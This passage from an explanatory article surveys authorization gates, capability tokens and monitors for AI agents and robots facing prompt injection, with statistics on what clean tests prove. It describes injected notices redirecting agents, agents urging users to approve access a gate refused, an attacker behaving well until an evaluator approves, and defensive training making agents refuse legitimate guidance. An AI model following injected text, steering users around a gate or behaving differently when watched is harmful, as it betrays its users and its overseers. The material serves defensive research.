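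The gate enforced the same rule in the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task authorised, and any request outside the list failed. For an approval, the list would name the application and the account, and for a webhook, the exact address. The list was empty for both attack tasks.

In all 70 attack runs with the gate, the agent sent the unauthorised request and the service rejected it every time. Agents often tried again, sending 103 requests in total, so a gate has to refuse repeated attempts as well as the first. The gate didn't make the agents less likely to follow the note. The gate allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

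In one test, the user authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs. The gate rejected each attempt because its list specified the account, whereas a gate that checked only the application's name would have allowed them. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no request in eight runs.

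These results assume the list is correct. In Hossen's tests, a simple program recognised the two exact forms of task that authorised an action and produced an empty list for everything else. Real users phrase requests in many ways, and software that interprets them will make mistakes. The service would also need a way to identify sessions used by an agent and a secure way to receive the list.

### Permission for a tool and permission for its arguments

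The two billing accounts illustrate Mellafe Zuvic's distinction between permission to use a tool and permission to use it with particular arguments. An agent may need a payment tool to pay a bill, but that doesn't authorise it to pay an attacker.

In a harder example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), the user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. The user never states the account number, so the gate can't just compare the payment with the request. It has to determine whether the number came from that bill or from somewhere else, such as an attacker's message.

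Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, one model plans using only the user's request, while another processes untrusted material. A special program runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. If an account number came from an attacker's message, the tag would still show that when the number reached the payment tool.

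*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) ties authority to a short-lived digital token. In its banking example, a token permits one payment within 30 seconds, and the agent must first have obtained permission to check the balance. The gate also checks where the recipient's account came from. It rejects an account that appears only in untrusted material, but accepts one that also appears in the user's request. It could still accept the wrong account if the user mentioned two for different purposes, since both came from a trusted source.

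ToolFence has a language model turn the user's request into specific permissions before the agent reads any untrusted material. Other software then checks every tool call against those permissions using a Petri net, a kind of state diagram in which an action can run only if the right tokens are in place. The user's request can create a payment token, but a tool's output can't. Making the payment uses up the token, so the agent can't make the same payment twice.

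The systems differ in what they tie authority to:

| System | What it ties authority to |
|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R | A robot and its signed mission, including objects, regions, limits and times |
| Hossen's gate | An application and account, or an exact webhook address |
| CaMeL | Individual data values, with their sources and permitted readers |
| AgentCap | An agent, session, action, resource, stated purpose, lifetime and number of calls |
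| ToolFence | A tool, its effect, the source of each argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses |

The stated purpose is a weak part of an AgentCap token because the model supplies it, and a compromised agent can claim a permitted purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and rely on the other checks to limit what the agent can do with a false claim.

Tying authority to an agent matters when several agents work together. Suppose a dispatch agent has permission for three deliveries to Station 101 and passes one to the hospital robot. Under AgentCap, the robot's permission must meet these conditions:

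a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The letters with a prime mark describe the robot's permission, and the others describe the dispatcher's. The action a and resource r must stay the same. The number of calls b can't increase, and the expiry time e can't move later. The number of further times an agent can pass the permission on, d, must decrease. The dispatcher can send the robot any message, but a message alone gives the robot no authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, and Hossen describes the approach as giving each agent its own permissions and checking every tool call against them.

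In tests on AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 percentage points on GPT-4o and 7.2 on GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or used a source that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. Others only needed the agent to write something in its answer, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

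Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each policy from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, then left it unchanged during the tests. They therefore did not adjust the policy to the attacks, but having the user tasks in advance still gave it an advantage over a policy that has to cover unseen requests.

ToolFence reports similar results. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by 2.0 percentage points. On a subset of runs, ToolFence had an overhead of 1.63 times, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. ToolFence's own designers made that comparison, so an independent test would be useful before choosing between the two systems on speed.

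### What a gate cannot decide

A gate can't detect that a mission permits too much. If the operator signs "deliver P1 to any nurse station", the gate has to allow Station 103, even if the operator meant only Station 101. Asking the operator to confirm the mission helps only if the operator reads it. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which suggests that many people will approve a broad mission without much thought.

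Making every permission narrow causes other mistakes. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao analysed a customer-service policy, they found that no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because two of the policy's rules conflicted. Software can find such contradictions before anyone uses the policy, but it can't determine whether the operator meant to include Station 103.

A legitimate change of plan may also come from a source without authority. If the notice outside Station 101 is genuine, the robot still has to wait until the operator signs a new mission, and the patient's medicine may be late. An attacker could put up false notices to make the robot keep stopping to ask for help. AuthGuard-R's proofs don't cover attacks that only cause delay.

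Hossen's gate has the same limitation. It refuses any webhook address supplied only by a page, even a legitimate one, so the user has to repeat the request with the address included. Every page-supplied address in the tests belonged to the attacker, so the gate's perfect record on authorised tasks doesn't account for refusals of legitimate addresses.

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions from outside. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a login code and tells the user to enter it on another page. An agent that ignored all outside instructions couldn't log in. When an agent needs a permission that the original request didn't produce, ToolFence uses a separate language model to decide whether the task requires it. This makes the system more flexible, but granting authority then depends partly on a model's judgement again.

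Permitted actions can also do harm. If a pharmacist puts the wrong drug in P1, the robot can deliver it to the right station, on time and at a safe speed, and both gates will accept every step. Harm can also come from a combination of permissions, such as reading patient records and sending messages outside the hospital. AgentCap can stop an agent from holding both permissions at once, but only if someone has listed the combination as dangerous.

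An agent's report to its user can also cause harm. In 49 of the 53 approval attacks that Hossen's gate blocked, the agent used its final answer to tell the user to approve the access request. A user who did so would grant the access that the service had just refused the agent, and the gate would have no grounds to block the approval because it would come from the account holder.

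## What does a test with no misses prove?

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that reached it, and Hossen's gate refused the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs. These results put an upper limit on each gate's miss rate, and more trials without a miss would lower that limit, but they don't show that either gate never misses. A gate that missed one attack in a hundred would still stop 109 in a row about a third of the time.

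### The upper limit after zero misses

Suppose a gate misses each attack with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of a miss in another. The gate stops one attack with probability 1 − p, so it stops all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

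(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit. It is close to 3/n once n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Over many tests, limits calculated this way will be at or above the true miss rate at least 95% of the time. That doesn't mean this particular gate's miss rate has a 95% chance of being below its limit.

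The same formula works for false alarms, with harmless requests as the trials:

| Clean result | Trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| AuthGuard-R, misses on actions proposed by language models | 109 | 2.7% |
| Hossen's gate, misses | 70 | 4.2% |
| AuthGuard-R, misses on handmade attacks | 11 | 24% |
| Hossen's gate, false alarms | 73 | 4.0% |
| Dorzhiev's filter, false alarms | 20 | 14% |
| AuthGuard-R, false alarms | 7 | 35% |

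Dorzhiev calls the false-alarm result preliminary, which is reasonable because a filter that blocks one harmless command in eight could still have let all 20 through by chance.

An upper limit on the error rate is good enough if it falls within a tolerance, which the tester should set in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, also had a check with no errors in 20 cases. Its tolerance was 20%, so an upper limit of 13.9% counted as a pass. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed.

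The number of clean tests needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, needs about 45 clean episodes to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and would need 59 for 95% confidence.

### From a rate to a fleet

A low miss rate can still produce misses when there are many attacks. If the true miss rate is 0.1% and a fleet of robots faces 1,000 independent attacks, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

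That calculation counts only attacks that reach the gate. In the AuthGuard-R trials, the planners followed the injected change 45% of the time. If the fleet's planners did the same, 1,000 notices would produce about 450 unauthorised proposals, and the chance of a miss would be about 36%. A planner that followed injected changes more often would raise the risk, even if the gate stayed the same.

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a miss, about 27 times as many as AuthGuard-R had. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. An operator who wanted at most a 5% chance of any miss in 1,000 attacks would need a miss rate of about 0.005%, and roughly 58,000 trials without a miss to demonstrate it.

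Some violations take several steps, and their risk also depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Testers often start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, because complete successes are rare.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. The tester wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within a given number of attempts. An attempt is one try at one milestone. These results support the claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

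An agent that must pass four milestones and starts again after each failure needs four successes in a row. If it has a small probability p of passing each milestone and makes B attempts, it completes the task with a probability of about Bp⁴. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. A hospital robot that saves false notes in its memory is closer to the second case, since an attacker can build on earlier notes. A tester who clears the memory between trials is testing the first case and may greatly overestimate how many attacks the robot can withstand.

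### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how strongly a test with no misses supports the claim that a system is safe. Its examples are chatbots that receive harmful requests, but the mathematics applies to any test whose trials pass or fail.

The simplest measure is false certification, the chance that a system with a real problem gets a clean result, which is again (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 1% harm rate would get a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% harm rate would get one 59% of the time. Reducing that 59% to 5% would take 2,995 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

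To measure how far belief should move, Kaur compares two hypotheses: the system has a high harm rate p_u, or it has a lower, acceptable rate p_s. A clean result multiplies the odds of the high rate by

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If Λ is 1, the result gives no information about which rate is correct. With 520 trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, only slightly less than the original 50%.

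Kaur calls the largest possible shift from one result, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. Suppose a clean result has to multiply the odds by τ or less to be useful, the budget allows N trials, and the acceptable rate is r times the high one. A clean result can then be useful only if the high rate is above about

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 trials with no misses and wants that result to at least halve the odds that the true miss rate is a given high rate rather than an acceptable rate half as large. The lowest high rate for which this is possible, p_min, is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If the high rate is below that, the developer needs some other kind of evidence.

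The stakes determine τ. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, τ is 0.01. The test then needs 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Running 915 trials is practical for most benchmarks. All three counts depend on assumed harm rates, and Kaur notes that there are few published estimates for the newest models.

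A tester can also raise the measured rate by counting more kinds of event. For a robot, the tester could count each time the planner proposes going somewhere forbidden, as well as each time the robot arrives there. The test then gives more information about the planner, but the gate's misses are still as rare as before.

### One failure against a clean result

Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 trials and an acceptable failure rate half the high rate, the two are equally strong when the high rate is 0.13%. One failure carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result when the high rate is 0.1%, but a clean result carries 1.4 times as much as one failure when the high rate is 1%.

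In the last comparison, a system with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. A clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single failure is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

None of this helps someone whose target is zero misses, because no number of clean trials can rule out a miss. A single confirmed miss is enough to show that the gate can miss, whatever the rate.

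### A strong attack can be a weak test

Kaur shows that a procedure's success rate at breaking systems isn't enough to judge how demanding a test it is. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds a failure in a bad system, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. If n separate runs find nothing, the odds that the system is bad are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean run cuts the odds to a ninth. A fixed benchmark with a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 requests to match that. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, one clean run cuts the odds only to two thirds. If both are 90%, a clean run proves nothing, because it is equally likely with a good or a bad system. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and real ones may be hard to estimate, especially q₀.

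To estimate q₁, a tester needs a system with a known flaw, such as a copy of the gate with the destination check removed. The tester could then see whether the attack gets the robot to Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava did something like this by accident when their trials exposed the mission that lacked a battery condition. But their adaptive attacker wasn't looking for flaws in the gate, so its failure to find more is weak evidence that none exist.

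The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. If an expert tries a hundred notices, changing each one in response to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed. Similarly, the agents in Hossen's 70 attack runs sent 103 requests, but the retries were responses to earlier refusals. Counting all 103 as trials would lower the upper limit from 4.2% to 2.9% without adding independent evidence.

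### Are the trials independent?

The 109 rejections came from only five kinds of mission change:

| Kind of change | Actions that reached the gate |
|---|---|
| Different object | 29 |
| Larger setting, such as speed | 23 |
| Untrusted text taken for an update | 22 |
| Larger area | 18 |
| Different goal or destination | 17 |
| Extra tool or sensor | 0 |

The last row doesn't support any limit, because neither planner proposed such an action. In the other rows, the trials repeated the same kind of attack with different random seeds, so many of the actions may have been nearly identical.

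Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters. If n trials come in groups of average size m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For the 109 actions, m is about 22. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to about 35 effective trials and raise the upper limit from 2.7% to roughly 8%. Perfect correlation would leave five effective trials and a limit of 45%. Nobody has measured the correlation, and Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula gives only an approximation.

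The test results are likely to be highly correlated because the gate is deterministic. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes a similar check for software agents, defines "deterministic" as always returning the same decision for the same inputs. If the gate rejects a drive to Station 103 once, it will reject the same drive a thousand times if the mission, state and time also match. The repeats might expose a crash or a timing fault, but they provide no more evidence about whether the rules are right. Getting that evidence requires tests with different objects, missions and states.

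Dorzhiev's filter shows how misleading repeated runs of the same message can be. Two of the 19 disguised messages accounted for every successful attack, working in 58 of 60 runs. If Dorzhiev had tried only the other 17, with 30 runs each, none of the 510 runs would have succeeded, and the apparent upper limit on the success rate would have been 0.6%. Counting each of the 17 messages as one trial would have given an upper limit of 16%, which is much more realistic.

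Attempts also aren't independent when a hidden cause affects the whole series. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, where an attempt succeeds only if some condition holds throughout the series. If the condition is a software fault present in 1% of robots, each milestone has a 1% success rate when tested separately. Treating the milestones as independent would give a 0.01% chance of passing both, but the actual chance is 1%, because a robot with the fault passes both.

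### Attackers outside the sample

Even if the trials are independent, a test with no misses supports an upper limit on the miss rate only for attacks like those tested. Kaur compared the requests in two benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary requests from real users and found that the benchmark requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. But without some reason to think the test resembles actual use, a result with no misses supports no limit on the miss rate in use.

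A tester has good reason to doubt that an adaptive attacker's messages will resemble the test messages. Someone trying to reach Station 103 looks for a notice that works and then uses it repeatedly, as Nasr and colleagues did against defences that had passed fixed tests, rather than drawing notices at random from the tester's collection. Even if a filter stopped 99.9% of the tester's messages, this attacker would need only one of the messages it missed.

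An attacker can also wait for the test to end. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers one who keeps access to the system but does nothing until the evaluator approves it. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker, so no evaluator can tell the difference. Suppose the evaluator approves unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and the approval then covers H trials with no further checks. The attacker can add an expected number of violations of at least

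H(v − p)(1 − γ)

where v is the violation rate under attack and p is the rate without one. Take 1,000 deliveries, an attack that works 20% of the time, no violations otherwise and a 95% chance of approval. The attacker can expect 190 violations. A longer or stricter test doesn't change this figure if it still approves unattacked systems 95% of the time.

Singh tried this strategy on simulated robots that work together. After approval, the attacker got the robots to plan movements that brought them within a set distance of each other in 34 of 36 episodes. Without an attack, this happened in 9 of 40 episodes in one setting and 18 of 40 in the other. In another experiment, a language model acting as the attacker received only noisy clues about whether the test was over, but it still concentrated its attacks after approval.

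Monitoring that continues after approval, and can withdraw that approval, reduces violations. Against an attacker that could see the monitor's rule and its current reading, violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 task opportunities. One drawback was that the system carried out fewer tasks.

Waiting does not work against a gate that allows no unauthorised actions, because v is then zero. The evaluator would need evidence other than the clean test to know that v is zero.

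### A measured zero and a proved zero

Chepuri and Srivastava measured no misses on 109 actions. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the gate can't pass an action outside the signed mission. The proof covers untested actions, so its strength doesn't depend on the number of trials. However, it guarantees only that actions the gate passes comply with the specification, which here is the mission as written.

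Because the battery condition was missing, the gate made no error by the proof's definition when it allowed the return to base, but the operator would call it a miss.

A specification that considers one run at a time can't describe some violations. Suppose a robot takes the left corridor when a patient has an infectious disease and the right corridor otherwise. The mission permits both routes, but anyone watching can learn the diagnosis. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine language models on software cases in which a leak showed up only when someone compared two runs. When the models judged actions one by one, eight of the nine blocked nothing in any of 30 trials. When shown both runs, eight of the nine flagged the problem in all 30. A gate could therefore be proved to allow no unauthorised single actions and still allow all of these leaks.

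A proof also rests on assumptions that have to be tested, and a test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the robot's positioning system identifies the right room in all 300 checks. The operator can rule out an error rate above about 1%, but over 1,000 room entries the robot could still enter the wrong room ten times, even though the gate works exactly as proved.

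## Why not tune a detector until it misses nothing?

A gate that refuses every action misses nothing, but it also stops the robot from doing any work. Zero misses is therefore a meaningful target only alongside a limit on false alarms.

Most detectors give each proposed action a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the gate blocks the action. Lowering the threshold blocks more unauthorised actions, but also more authorised ones. It doesn't make the detector better at telling them apart, which takes a better model or better information.

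### Ten real alarms in a thousand

Suppose a hospital's robots propose 100,000 actions, of which 10 are unauthorised. The detector has a recall of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of unauthorised actions, and it also flags 1% of authorised ones. The expected number of alarms is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,010

Only about 10 of the alarms are real. An operator who spent a minute on each would need 17 hours to find those 10.

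Let π be the share of actions that are unauthorised, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Then the share of alarms that are real is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Because unauthorised actions are so rare here (π = 0.01%), the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A detector with perfect recall would catch, on average, only 0.1 more unauthorised actions per 100,000 actions.

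The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that a particular action is unauthorised, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Insisting on zero misses amounts to treating a miss as infinitely bad (an infinite C_m), so the gate has to block any action with the slightest chance of being unauthorised. Even with a finite C_m, the gate may have to block most actions. If one action in 10,000 is unauthorised, an operator who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should block every action for which the detector provides no evidence either way.

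### False warnings that stop a robot

For a robot, a false alarm may mean late medicine or a sudden stop mid-movement. An attacker can also cause false alarms. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on a simulated home robot. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of nearby speech, then chose one of 25 actions. The researchers added short false warnings to the transcript, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor.

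They compared seven sets of standing instructions, including one that told the model to trust the audio and another that told it to treat all audio as unreliable. The table shows how often the five most effective warnings stopped the robot or disrupted it in any way. Disruption includes stops, needless calls for human help, and replies that acknowledge the warning without continuing the task.

| Model | Trusts audio: stopped | Trusts audio: disrupted | Distrusts audio: stopped | Distrusts audio: disrupted |
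|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without preventing it. Qwen fits this best, because it mostly switched from halting to acknowledging warnings. But Qwen's 98% disruption rate overstates the attack's effect. The researchers attribute 31.5 percentage points to the attack, which implies that Qwen stalled in about two thirds of trials that had no false warning. Gemini doesn't fit the conclusion in this test, since its disruption fell from 77% to 5%. In four-turn conversations, however, false warnings still disrupted Gemini in 31% of the turns where they appeared.

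The stronger objection to telling a robot to distrust audio is that it then ignores real dangers too. Under that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The transcript of a real warning can be identical to that of a false one, in which case no instruction about the text can help a model tell them apart.

More information can help the model tell false reports from true ones. False reports of a spill on the floor, which a camera could check, rarely stopped the robot, while false reports of an overheating motor stopped it several times as often. A temperature reading from the motor would let the model check those too. Steinberg and Gal also recommend verifying speakers' voices before transcription and leaving some safety decisions to hardware, but they didn't test either.

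### Wet paint and a misleading artwork

Written warnings create the same problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for an agent's inability to tell which text in its surroundings should affect its actions. In one demonstration, a user asked a real robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, not knowing that a handwritten note warned of wet paint. The arm's GPT-4o agent ignored the note and planned the move. In another, the agent refused a legitimate request because an artwork near the arm contained words about stopping and looking around.

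The agent needed to pay more attention to text in the first case and less in the second, so making it more cautious about all text, or less cautious about all text, would fix only one mistake. Chang and colleagues measured this on a software agent that edits pictures. Some pictures carried a helpful notice, such as a copyright warning, and others carried misleading instructions. The agent's plan moved towards what the text said in 56% of the helpful cases and 8% of the misleading ones. A filter that treated all text in a picture as an attack reduced both figures to zero.

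Their own defence uses three model calls. The first transcribes any text in the picture, the second judges whether it is a legitimate constraint, and the third makes the plan. This raised the helpful figure to 99% and lowered the misleading one to 1%. The judge can still be wrong. This is serious because, once the judge accepts a notice, the planner no longer receives the user's instruction and plans from the notice alone.

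A gate could instead let any notice make the robot stop or ask, but let none make it do more than its mission permits. The wet-paint note would then stop the arm, and the notice outside Station 101 could delay the robot but couldn't send it to Station 103. However, the artwork would also stop the arm, and anyone with a pen or a loudspeaker could hold up deliveries.

### Agents that learn to distrust their tools

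Training a model to resist injected orders can have a similar side effect. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a study of software agents, describes an agent whose user has told it to change a password without further help. The original model retrieves the verification code through its tools and changes the password. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code.

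Dhouib and colleagues think the cause is that defensive training repeatedly rewards a model for ignoring instructions in tool outputs but gives it few examples in which following them is right.

RAISED therefore has a frozen copy of the model write tasks that can be completed only by following legitimate guidance from a tool. The frozen copy solves each task and then writes injections for the tool outputs. A second copy trains on both the clean and the injected versions, learning in both cases to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities on the clean version. It thus learns to behave as if the injection were absent while still using the rest of the tool's output.

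The results below are for Google's Gemma model on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content may contain instructions that the agent needs to follow:

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++, an earlier method | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 60.0% | 1.6% |

On five other sets of tool-use tasks, SecAlign++ raised Gemma's score on four and lowered it by one point on the fifth. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much a task relies on outside guidance, so a developer who tested only simpler tasks could miss it.

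RAISED shows that better training can reduce misses with little loss of useful work, which moving a threshold can't do. But these tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke a similarly trained model once they adapted their attacks to it.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no defence can eliminate misses. They start from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it is shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions.

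An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, someone may email the agent that the department head has approved a refund. If that is true, the agent should pay. An agent that cannot check must either accept some false claims or reject some true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this argument informally.

They also wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two widely used injection detectors performed close to chance at telling the versions apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. This counts less against the detectors than it seems to, because whether the assistant had that authority depended on the user's instructions, which the detectors never saw.

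Llama 3.3 70B, which was given the instructions, also made many mistakes. When the user had authorised only reading and summarising, it replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the neutral ones, so the false claim can't explain most of its unauthorised replies. A version trained to resist injection did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively.

The argument depends on the agent having no way to verify the claim. A hospital can provide one by accepting changes only when the operator has signed them. It would then reject an unsigned notice that the operator approved Station 103, whether or not the notice is true, and a genuine approval would need one more signature. For claims that nobody can check, the argument establishes a trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it doesn't show that misses must occur.

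Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker can mislead the agent about whether an action is worthwhile, for instance by inventing a story about an urgent need. A gate that compares destinations is unaffected by such stories, but the operator who decides whether to sign a new mission may still believe them.

### Undecidable in general

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that no program can examine an arbitrary agent in advance and always correctly tell whether it will ever break its permissions.

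The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. For any program M and input w, we can build an agent that simulates M on w and deletes a protected file if and only if the simulation stops. A perfect checker could determine whether this agent ever deletes the file, and therefore whether M stops on w. Since no program can do that for every M and w, no perfect checker exists.

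This rules out perfect prediction of arbitrary agents, but a gate doesn't have to predict whether an agent will propose the deletion. It can refuse the deletion when the agent proposes it. A checker can also approve only the agents it can prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing is always safe.

They extend the argument to checks made during a run, because an innocent-looking step may prepare for a harmful one, and foreseeing that would again require simulating the agent. This is a problem only if no later step is forbidden on its own, since the gate can refuse a forbidden step when the agent attempts it. For a harmful combination of permitted steps, such as reading patient records and then messaging outsiders, the gate needs a record of what the agent has already read and a rule about what the agent may send afterwards,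 but it still doesn't need to predict what the agent will do.

### Too many attacks for a list of rules

A third argument is about coverage. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, studied monitors whose rules each forbid a particular tool call soon after certain others, such as a transfer shortly after a balance check. Let p₁ be the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share that follow the next most common, and so on. If each rule covers one pattern and each attack follows one pattern, a monitor with n rules has

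recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

With eight rules and a hundred equally common patterns, for example, the monitor can catch at most 8% of attacks.

Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini and used them to monitor agents running on eight models. The monitor caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attacks took many different forms. Zhang had switched off two of the rules because they flagged more than 5% of ordinary tasks, which lowered coverage by an estimated 20 to 28 percentage points.

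The experiment supports the theorem less well than it seems to. Zhang counted patterns only among the attacks that the monitor had missed, so the calculated ceilings don't describe all the attacks. New rules derived from attacks on Gemini didn't improve recall, even though the ceiling for that model was 27%. The theorem can't explain why recall stayed so far below the ceiling.

The theorem is sound, but it applies only to lists of forbidden patterns. A rule that permits only delivery to Station 101 blocks delivery to every wrong station, however the attacker persuades the robot to go there. But it also raises a false alarm whenever the operator legitimately wants something the rule doesn't permit.

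### Do several layers solve the problem?

Engineers often combine imperfect checks, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two checks each miss 10% of unauthorised actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions will get past both.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether errors really are independent, using 1,119 proposed actions by software agents. A gate should have blocked 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table gives results for two pairs:

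| Pair | Misses alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges often missed the same actions. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that a stack is worth:

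n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the share of actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. In Yang's tests, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. The judges may share blind spots, or some actions may be harder for any judge to assess, but Yang's data don't show which.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Adding a set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the stacks of three judges had already stopped every additional action the new rules caught.

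The results also depend on how uncertain cases are scored. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of allowing or blocking them. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch.

No attacker adapted to the layers in this test. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge as protection. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set from areas they weren't written for.

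Extra layers also add false alarms, because any layer can block an authorised action. In the hospital example, adding a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would catch about 0.1 more unauthorised actions and raise about 990 more false alarms in every 100,000 actions.

### Error rates in a commercial classifier

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a product from Agent Approve. The product checks each tool call by a coding agent against rules such as "permanently deletes data", then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. The paper compared 24 models as the classifier.

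Clearer rules helped a model called Jev 1.14 miss fewer hazards and interrupt fewer harmless actions at the same threshold. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, it detected 89.3% of hazards. It wrongly flagged only 2.5% of cases per rule, but any of 23 rules could interrupt an action, so it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When the rules came with examples of what they did and didn't cover, it detected 98.2% of hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions (12 of 252).

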